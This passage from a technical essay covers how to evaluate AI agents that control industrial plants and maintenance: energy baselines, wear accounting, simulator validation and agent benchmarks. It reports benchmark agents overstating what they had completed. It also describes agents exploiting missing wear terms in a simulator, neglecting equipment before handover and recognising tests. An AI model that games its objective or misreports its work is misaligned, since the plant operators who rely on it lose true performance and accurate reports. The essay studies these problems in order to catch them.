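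The 40 percent saving at Yokkaichi is relative to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. The field test also included a shutdown for maintenance and repairs, and clean equipment can need less steam regardless of who or what controls it. Yokogawa cites the shutdown as evidence of robustness because the same control model still worked after the plant was modified. The shutdown was also a chance to check the valves for wear, but the company published no findings about this.

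Later studies have reported similar savings. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on a commercial data centre's old records, then let it control the centre's fans and water valves. During 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 percent. Its reward penalised fast fans, open valves and high temperatures, but not wear. Saving energy doesn't always increase wear, though. Slower fans probably last longer, unless the agent changes their speed much more often.

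At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs acid gas) and about 5 percent in power use. If the agents achieve this by circulating less amine, each litre has to carry more acid gas, and this tends to corrode steel faster. The company's announcement includes no corrosion measurements.

Process agents may soon be much more common. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the version of its plant control system on sale since 19 November 2026 includes AI functions as standard. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that results from data-centre deployments have not kept pace with the algorithms.

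### Baselines adjusted for weather and load

A chiller plant uses less electricity in a cool month whoever controls it. The usual correction is to fit a formula to records from before the agent, then use it to predict what the old controller would have used in the agent's weather. Suppose that on days with a mean temperature $T$ above 15°C, the old controller used

$$E(T)=4{,}000+300\,(T-15)$$

kilowatt-hours. The last month under the old controller averaged 25°C and 7,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and the agent's first month averaged 20°C and 5,200. The agent seems to have saved 26 percent. But the formula gives 5,500 for the old controller at 20°C, so the adjusted saving is about 5 percent. If the formula itself is off by 5 percent, there may be no saving at all.

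A real formula would also include the cooling load, humidity and day of the week. Luo and colleagues avoided choosing a formula by sorting the hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and load. They compared the two controllers only within each group, then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it.

The condition of the equipment is harder to adjust for. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose capacity over months to years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, and that their efficiency rises immediately after cleaning. If staff clean the chillers just before the agent takes over, the agent gets credit for the improvement. An analyst could prevent this by adding the chillers' measured efficiency to the formula, but the result would then leave out any efficiency lost because the agent's settings foul the chillers, which is a worse problem.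 The formula would treat that fouling as an outside influence, like the weather. Adjusting for the cleaning dates is safer, provided the agent doesn't influence them.

The measurements also have to cover everything the agent affects. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, examine trials in which advanced software controls only some of the rooms. If the software lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters have to replace it. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 covered a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this flow. With one controlled zone and one neighbour, counting only the controlled zone overstates the saving by

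$$\alpha_{12}\int_0^\tau a(t)\,\bigl(T_1(t)-\tilde T_1(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones, $a$ is the price of heat, and $T_1-\tilde T_1$ is how much colder the software keeps its zone than the old controller did. For a room with no outside walls, and with prices that change slowly, the whole saving is fictitious.

*Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a two-storey house over a 90-day heating season, with software controlling the lower floor. In the case with a heat pump and time-of-day electricity prices, the lower floor's heating bill fell from 350 to 247 dollars, but the upper floor's rose from 731 to 771. The house saved 62 dollars, so the lower floor's saving of 103 dollars overstated the whole house's saving by 65 percent. Measured savings omit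 wear in much the same way, except that the cost of wear falls in later years instead of on another floor.

### Alternating two controllers on one plant

Many plants have only one chiller system or one distillation column, so they can't randomise by machine. They can instead alternate between the agent and the old controller, as Luo and colleagues did daily. Differences in weather and load then tend to even out. The main weakness is carry-over, where one controller's actions affect the next one's results.

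Suppose both controllers use 5,000 kilowatt-hours a day when they run alone. The agent leaves the building slightly warm at the end of its day, and the old controller needs an extra 200 kilowatt-hours to cool it the next morning. The agent, which always takes over a cool building, uses 4,800 kilowatt-hours on its days, while the old controller uses 5,200. The trial shows a saving of about 8 percent when the true saving is zero.

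Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover for this reason. Whether two hours is enough depends on how long the building holds its heat. The lower floor of Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated house has a time constant of 6.4 hours. If its heating stayed fixed, 73 percent of a temperature difference would remain after two hours and 2 percent after a day. An easy check is to repeat the analysis with gaps of four and eight hours and see whether the saving changes.

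Longer periods also help, because each handover then affects a smaller share of the data. In the example with no true saving, switching weekly instead of daily would reduce the false saving from 8 percent to about 1 percent, and switching monthly would reduce it to 0.3 percent. But a three-month trial has only three monthly periods, so one heatwave could decide the result.

Neither remedy works for wear. A warm building returns to normal within a day or two, but a cracked compressor blade stays cracked however long the plant waits, and both controllers then have to run the damaged compressor. If the compressors would last 15 years under the old controller and 10 under the agent, they would last 12 if the two controllers alternated. The compressors' condition at a handover doesn't show which controller did more of the damage.

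Shared wear can also leave the measured saving unchanged while the true saving shrinks. Suppose the agent uses 9 percent less energy than the old controller on equally clean equipment, but its settings foul the heat exchangers. After a year of alternating days, the fouling adds 4 percent to energy use under either controller, so the trial still shows a saving of 9 percent. If the agent had run every day, the fouling might have added 8 percent. Its energy use would then be $0.91\times1.08$, or 98 percent of what the old controller would have used with clean exchangers, a saving of only 2 percent.

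Fouling is reversible, so a plant could clean its exchangers at each handover and run each controller for several months, long enough for a difference in fouling to develop. Comparing permanent damage requires separate equipment. A plant with two identical compressors, for example, could have the agent run one and the old controller run the other. A single pair is weak evidence, because two compressors can wear differently under the same controller.

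### Charging wear to the agent

Plants can estimate wear as it happens and charge the agent for it immediately. A simple damage model adds up the share of life that each kind of use consumes. Engineers call this Miner's rule, and its general form is

$$D=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of use of type $i$ so far and $N_i$ is the amount that would wear out the equipment by itself. The equipment is due for replacement when $D$ reaches 1.

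Suppose that either 150,000 running hours or 3,750 starts would wear out the 3-million-dollar compressor set. Each hour then costs 20 dollars and each start 800. The old controller ran the set for 8,000 hours a year with 50 starts, and the agent runs it for the same number of hours with 175 starts:

| | Old controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wear from running hours, per year | $160,000 | $160,000 |
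| Wear from starts, per year | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| Total wear, per year | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Life of the set | 15 years | 10 years |

The 125 extra starts account for the whole 100,000 dollars, and the plant can count them from the first day. They saved an average of 800 dollars of energy each, but some must have saved more and others less. If the agent's reward includes the charge for each start, the agent can keep the starts that save more than the charge and drop the rest, leaving the plant better off than under either policy in the table.

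Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated house shows how easily an agent can cut energy costs at the expense of added wear. By their formulas, about 41 of the 62 dollars saved came from using electricity at cheaper times. The software ran the lower floor's heat pump at full power before each morning and evening price rise, then almost stopped it. With two of these swings a day for 90 days, each swing saved about 23 cents. The simulation did not include the cost of wear. If the heat pump costs 6,000 dollars, this strategy loses money unless the pump can withstand at least 26,000 swings.

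Damage from temperature needs a different kind of model. Many chemical ageing processes speed up according to the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate is proportional to $e^{-E/(RT)}$, where $E$ is the activation energy of the process, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. With an activation energy of 200 kilojoules per mole, a catalyst ages about 49 percent faster at 510°C than at 500°C, which shortens a three-year life to about two years. If an agent gets more product by raising the temperature ten degrees, its evaluation should count the lost year of catalyst life against that gain.

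To calculate this charge, the plant should record how long the equipment spends at each temperature, especially near its limits, because the average temperature isn't enough. If the agent holds the temperature at 490°C half the time and 510°C the other half, the average is still 500°C, but the catalyst ages about 8 percent faster than at a steady 500°C. Counts of starts, valve movements and hours near a limit are easy to collect because the control system already has the data, and they are useful even without a damage model. For example, if valve movements triple after an agent takes over, an engineer should inspect the valves.

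Limits on operating conditions are the most common protection. Luo and colleagues limited each chiller to turning on and off once every two hours. Their agent's reward was based on energy alone and it looked only 15 minutes ahead, so nothing in its objective discouraged frequent starts. They also used fixed rules to choose how many chillers ran, and did not let the agent control the order in which chillers started, partly because facility managers wanted to balance running time over several weeks. The learned part of the agent therefore had little control over some of the decisions most likely to cause wear. These restrictions made serious damage less likely in the trial, but because of them the trial provides little evidence about agents with more freedom.

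A limit prevents the worst behaviour but gives the agent no reason to reduce wear within it. For the compressor set, a limit of one start every two hours would still allow 4,380 starts a year, more than enough to wear it out. A yearly limit of 60 starts would protect it much better, but could prevent a start that would save 5,000 dollars. It seems best to use fixed limits for conditions that could cause an accident and charges for gradual wear.

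### When the damage model is wrong

Many engineers would object that nobody has validated these damage models for the plant in question. The figure of 3,750 starts might come from a manufacturer's tests on a different design. Miner's rule ignores the order in which loads occur, and parts often fail well before or after the sum reaches 1. If a start actually costs 400 dollars, the plant gains 50,000 dollars a year from the agent in the example, but if a start costs 1,600 dollars, the plant loses 100,000 a year.

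Estimated wear is only a surrogate for real wear, so an agent can also exploit whatever the model leaves out. If the model counts only starts and running hours, the agent may keep the compressors running at very low flow to avoid a restart. Low flow can cause surge, in which gas briefly flows backwards through a compressor and shakes it violently. Penalizing starts could then cause more damage than not penalizing them.

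The objection is a good reason to distrust precise wear charges, but not to leave wear out. Ignoring wear sets its cost per start at zero, which is also unvalidated and almost certainly a worse estimate. Engineers often don't need a precise figure. The agent in the example breaks even at 800 dollars a start, so if they believe the true cost is between 100 and 300 dollars, the agent is worth using. If they believe it is between 400 and 1,600, the energy saving may not cover the wear, and they should restrict starts until they have a better estimate. In either case, a separate limit on low flow would deal with surge.

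The plant can also correct the model over time if it keeps the original counts as well as the charges. Suppose it has a second, identical compressor set under the old controller. After six years, the model predicts that the agent's set has used 60 percent of its life and the other set 40 percent. Inspectors open both and estimate 46 and 36 percent. The agent's set has had 750 more starts and the same running hours, so the ten-point gap implies a cost of about 400 dollars per start. If each inspection is accurate to within five points at 95 percent confidence, the cost could be anywhere from about 120 to 680 dollars, which rules out the original estimate of 800.

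## What simulators and agent benchmarks can show

An agent's effect on a compressor can take six years to appear, so a plant can first test the agent by replaying old records to it, running it in a simulated plant, or giving it questions and tasks. Only the simulated plant can show a delayed consequence of the agent's own decisions. A replay is no guide once the agent chooses differently from the staff, as with HardwareDx, and a question or task ends when the agent completes it. A simulated plant can simulate decades of operation after a decision, but it shows only the consequences that its builders included.

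### Run-to-failure data

Much of the research on forecasting failures, including the turbofan study by Xie and colleagues, uses simulated engines from NASA's C-MAPSS software. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues describe how they made the data in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008). Each engine started with a random amount of wear. The researchers then made the flow and efficiency of its parts decline exponentially at a random rate, and used a thermodynamic model to calculate the sensor readings. One of the resulting sets has 248 engines for training and 249 for testing, with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, according to NASA's catalogue entry *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*.

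These data contain one snapshot of sensor readings per flight. *CruiseBench* (2026) contrasts them with NASA's newer N-CMAPSS dataset, which contains whole flights simulated from recorded flight profiles, with wear that depends on how the engine has been used.

Neither set includes maintenance, but staff in a real fleet replace most parts before they fail, which censors the records. Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated more than 500 engine histories with maintenance in *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*. Parts wear slowly, normally or fast, and can switch between these speeds. Each service restores 60 to 80 percent of the lost condition. But the services happen at random times, regardless of the engine's condition, so these data lack the confounding by indication found in field records.

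Simulated failures can also be far too common. *Optimizing Predictive Maintenance in Intelligent Manufacturing* (2025) simulates 50 machines with a failure rate of 2 percent per record, so that there are enough failures to learn from. If each record stood for a week, that would be about 100 times the rate of severe failures in the pump fleet.

Field data are scarcer, but some companies have published them. Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *SCANIA Component X dataset*, released records of one engine component in Scania trucks. Of the 23,550 trucks in the training set, 2,272 had the component repaired or replaced. The dataset labels all of these as failures, including any precautionary replacements. Scania also altered the repair rates to keep them confidential. The data are useful for comparing forecasting methods but cannot show how often the component really fails. For aircraft,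 *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (2022) provides real maintenance records and notes that it would be unethical to ask pilots to fly faulty aircraft to collect more.

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) combines 24 public datasets into a test for AI agents. Three are simulated, and the others include oil wells, wind turbines, hard disks and the Scania trucks. An agent has two hours to write a program that makes forecasts or diagnoses for machines it has not seen. On average, the programs from the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, removed 43 percent of the error of two simple models. That average counts a program as zero if it did worse than the simple models. When scores could go negative, Astra fell to 34 percent and Kimi K3 came first with 38 percent. The second way of scoring suits maintenance better,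 because a bad forecast can do more harm than no forecast.

Current agents can build good forecasting models for unfamiliar machines. But the evaluation replays past data, so the machine's outcome is already fixed and nobody acts on the forecast.

### Tasks for language-model agents

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on questions that maintenance staff might ask. The team spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 tasks, mainly about four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. The agents can draw on 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how parts fail, and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. The team has since revised the benchmark.

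Four specialised agents share the work. One fetches sensor data, one matches kinds of failure to the sensors that can detect them, one makes forecasts and looks for anomalies, and one handles work orders. A coordinating agent calls them, either choosing each step after seeing the last result or writing a complete plan first. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The recent readings are all zero because the chiller was off, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough data.

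A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads each agent's steps and scores the agent on completing the task, retrieving the right data and verifying the result. The researchers chose this judge after comparing candidates with four human experts on 40 tasks, where GPT-4.1 matched the experts only 69 percent of the time.

GPT-4.1 completed 65 percent of the tasks when it worked step by step, but only 38 percent when it had to plan first. No model exceeded 46 percent when planning first. Llama 4 Maverick's step-by-step score rose from 59 to 66 percent once the specialised agents could ask for clarification. These models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The 881 recorded runs also included 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed, which would be a serious fault in software that closes work orders.

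The benchmark's simulated sensor environment is a database of stored readings, so ignoring an alarm doesn't change a chiller's later readings. Some tasks concern long periods, such as whether a yearly rise in repairs justifies buying a new machine, but the score depends only on the agent's answer. A high score therefore shows that an agent can find data, use its tools and recognise when data are missing. One agent could replace bearings at three years and another with the same score at six, and by the third year the second would have more than twice as many failures. A low score is more useful to a plant, because an agent that can't find a chiller's readings shouldn't schedule its maintenance.

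Writing tasks by hand is slow. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates it for power transformers. The software gathers information from research papers and the plant's database, sets the number of tasks for each subject, and has a language model write them. Automatic checks reject duplicates and tasks that refer to sensors that don't exist. The software can also write tasks with no valid answer, to test whether an agent refuses them. The tasks averaged 74 out of 100 for quality, but 80 of the 100 points depended on a language model's judgement, and no engineer rated the tasks. If the model that writes and judges the tasks is wrong about transformers, an agent that makes the same mistake will score well.

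In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) had the language model write database queries instead of searching documents. The queries ran on their company's graph database, which stores links such as which sensor monitors which failure. They report that GPT-4's score rose from 65 to 82 percent, but the two figures come from different scoring methods. On the benchmark's own scale, GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but with a different judge.

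Their most revealing result is that hand-written rules, with no language model, scored 99 percent. For 53 of the 139 tasks in their version, the rules supplied the answer without using the graph. A program that can't assess a new situation can therefore get an almost perfect score if its developers know what kinds of question to expect.

### Predictive validity

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast performance in use. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should choose agents by how well their ranking holds up under new conditions, not by their average score. An average can hide differences that matter in a plant, such as cost, speed and sensitivity to wording.

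*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition based on AssetOpsBench. Teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers then ran the best entries on hidden tasks about other types of equipment. For 20 entries that improved the agent's planning, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For 13 entries that improved how the agent carried out a plan, the correlation was −0.13.

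The second figure is weak evidence because each round had only 11 tasks. A score of about 54 percent on 11 tasks has a standard error of 15 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of similar teams by chance. The leading team's score fell from eight tasks to five. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

*PHMForge* (Li and Feng, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It has 99 tasks on eight classes of equipment, and a fixed program checks the answers. Patel and colleagues report a pass rate of 84 percent on bearings but only 43 percent on motors. The bearing score would be of little use to a plant with many motors.

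They propose three tests of whether a ranking holds. The evaluator can keep some tasks back at random, rank agents on some types of equipment and check the ranking on the others, or reword the tasks and rename the machines. The researchers would give up their claim unless the rank correlation stayed below 0.85 in at least two of the three. But a correlation describes a test across many agents, so it can't rank any single agent. For that, they suggest the score

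$$PV=\alpha\,\bar Y-\beta\,\sigma-\gamma\,\text{IQR},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the agent's average score, $\sigma$ measures how much its rank changes between the three tests, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its task scores. They have not yet set the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

This is a position paper without new experiments, and all three tests compare one set of task scores with another. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking the rankings to results in use, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

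Evaluators of maintenance agents can start with policies whose long-run cost is known. The table compares six replacement ages for the pump fleet, using the bearing lives and costs assumed earlier. The first-year figures are for a fleet that has just switched from the three-year rule.

| Replacement age (years) | Cost per pump, first year | Cost per pump per year, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.685 |
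| 3 | 0.61 | 0.609 |
| 3.4 | 0.53 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.648 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.695 |
| Never | 0.39 | 1.128 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.46, so choosing among these policies by their first-year cost would tend to be worse than choosing at random. An evaluator can check any other test the same way, by building several agents that differ in known ways, including some that neglect the pumps, and seeing whether the test ranks them correctly. Once several plants have used different agents, the evaluator can also compare the test's ranking with the wear on bearings removed from each plant.

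### Validating a simulator without enough failures

Those long-run costs are only as reliable as the simulator or formula that produced them. Comparing counts of simulated and real severe failures is a poor way to check a simulator. Suppose a simulator predicts one severe failure a year for a fleet that averages two. Over three years, the plant has six and the simulator predicts three. If the simulator were right, six or more would still occur 8 percent of the time, so the plant couldn't reject the predicted rate at the 5 percent level.

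Wear measurements are much more plentiful, because staff remove about 190 working bearings in those three years. If wear varies between bearings with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the measured average is accurate to within about three points. That is precise enough to detect a simulator that underpredicts average wear by five points. The plant can also check each step towards a severe failure separately, for example by seizing bearings on a test rig and counting how often the shaft seal fails.

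The comparison has to treat simulated and plant records alike. The evaluator runs the old policy in the simulator, keeps only what the plant would have recorded, and compares the result with the plant's records. If the plant stops recording a bearing's life when staff replace it, the simulated record should stop there too.

Even a perfect match under the old policy doesn't validate the simulator for a new one. Three Weibull curves fitted the records equally well up to 3.4 years in the earlier example, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a six-year rule:

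| Weibull shape in the simulator | Cost per pump per year, three-year rule | Cost per pump per year, six-year rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.484 | −26% |
| 2 (the true shape) | 0.609 | 0.695 | +14% |
| 3 | 0.573 | 1.007 | +76% |

The evaluator should therefore run the agent in every version of the simulator that fits the records. If the agent beats the old rule in all of them, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If it wins in only some, the plant needs data on older bearings, from a rig or from a few pumps that run past the limit.

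### How an agent exploits missing wear

A simulator can fit all the old records and still lack a kind of wear that only the agent would cause. Suppose two pumps share a job, each running at half flow all year, and the simulator calculates bearing wear only from running hours. An agent with the goal of reducing bearing wear could alternate the pumps, running one at full flow while the other is stopped. Each bearing would then run for half as many hours, so its simulated life would double.

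In reality, the fatigue life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of its load. If full flow puts 50 percent more load on the bearing, each hour causes $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, times as much damage. The bearing runs half the hours, so it wears about 1.7 times as fast as before. The agent has shortened the bearing's life by 41 percent, while the simulator shows a 100 percent gain.

Nobody would have noticed this fault under the old operators, because they always ran both pumps at half flow. A fixed replacement rule wouldn't exploit it, since the rule never changes the load. A learning agent could, because it searches for actions that the simulator penalizes little. NASA's original engine data have the same fault, because wear follows a preset curve. In a simulator built the same way, an agent that controlled thrust could run the engine at full thrust without causing extra wear.

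The evaluator can look for such problems by comparing how the agent runs the machines with how operators ran them. If the agent spends half its time at loads that operators almost never used, the simulator's estimate of wear at those loads is a guess. An engineer should then work out what damage those loads could cause, add it to the simulator and test the agent again. In the pump example, adding one formula would remove the false gain.

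### A test built for delay

AssetOpsBench, PHMForge and the test by Chen and colleagues all stop scoring once the agent delivers its answer or program. A test for delayed harm has to continue much longer, and the evaluator needs to know what harm there is to find.

For the pumps, an evaluator could simulate a fleet of 200 and plant slow faults in it. Some bearings have a crack that won't affect vibration for two years, some shaft seals weaken without any sign, and a few safety switches have already failed. The evaluator records when each fault began and when an inspection could first have found it. The fleet should also have some harmless oddities, such as a pump that has always been noisy, so that an agent can't do well by replacing everything.

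The simulation has to run long enough for wear to affect the results. Under the six-year rule, total costs don't overtake those of the old rule until the fourth year, so a three-year test would wrongly favour the six-year rule. A twelve-year run would cover two full replacement intervals and, with 200 pumps, provide the 2,400 pump-years that the earlier calculation required in each arm to detect a doubling of severe failures. For comparison, the evaluator runs the same fleet under the old rule, with the same faults and weather. Rarer failures need the sampling methods described earlier.

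Scoring should continue after the agent stops. Suppose the six-year rule runs for three years and the old rule then resumes. At the handover, the agent appears to have saved 33 units, but staff now have to replace about 168 bearings that are past the three-year limit. The renewed fleet is then cheaper to run for a while. If the evaluator counts both effects until the difference between the fleets fades, the agent's three years cost about 30 units more than the old rule would have. If the handover came after one year, the apparent saving of 44 units would shrink to about zero.

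The simulation should hide when the agent's control will end, or the agent could save money by neglecting the pumps in the last year. The agent also shouldn't be able to identify the test. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could name 22 of their 24 datasets from the documentation alone, so a simulated plant with new names and new faults is safer than a public one.

Such a test is slow when the agent runs on a language model. One decision per pump per week for twelve years comes to about 125,000 decisions, which take two weeks at ten seconds each. The evaluator can shorten this by calling the agent only when a reading changes or a job is due, as long as the agent would work that way in the plant.

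The choice of faults matters more than the speed. Someone independent of the agent's supplier should choose them, partly from accident reports, and some should affect the monitoring itself, like the full data card on the helicopter G-REDL. The tests will still lack faults nobody has thought of, so an agent that passes should start with a few closely monitored pumps.
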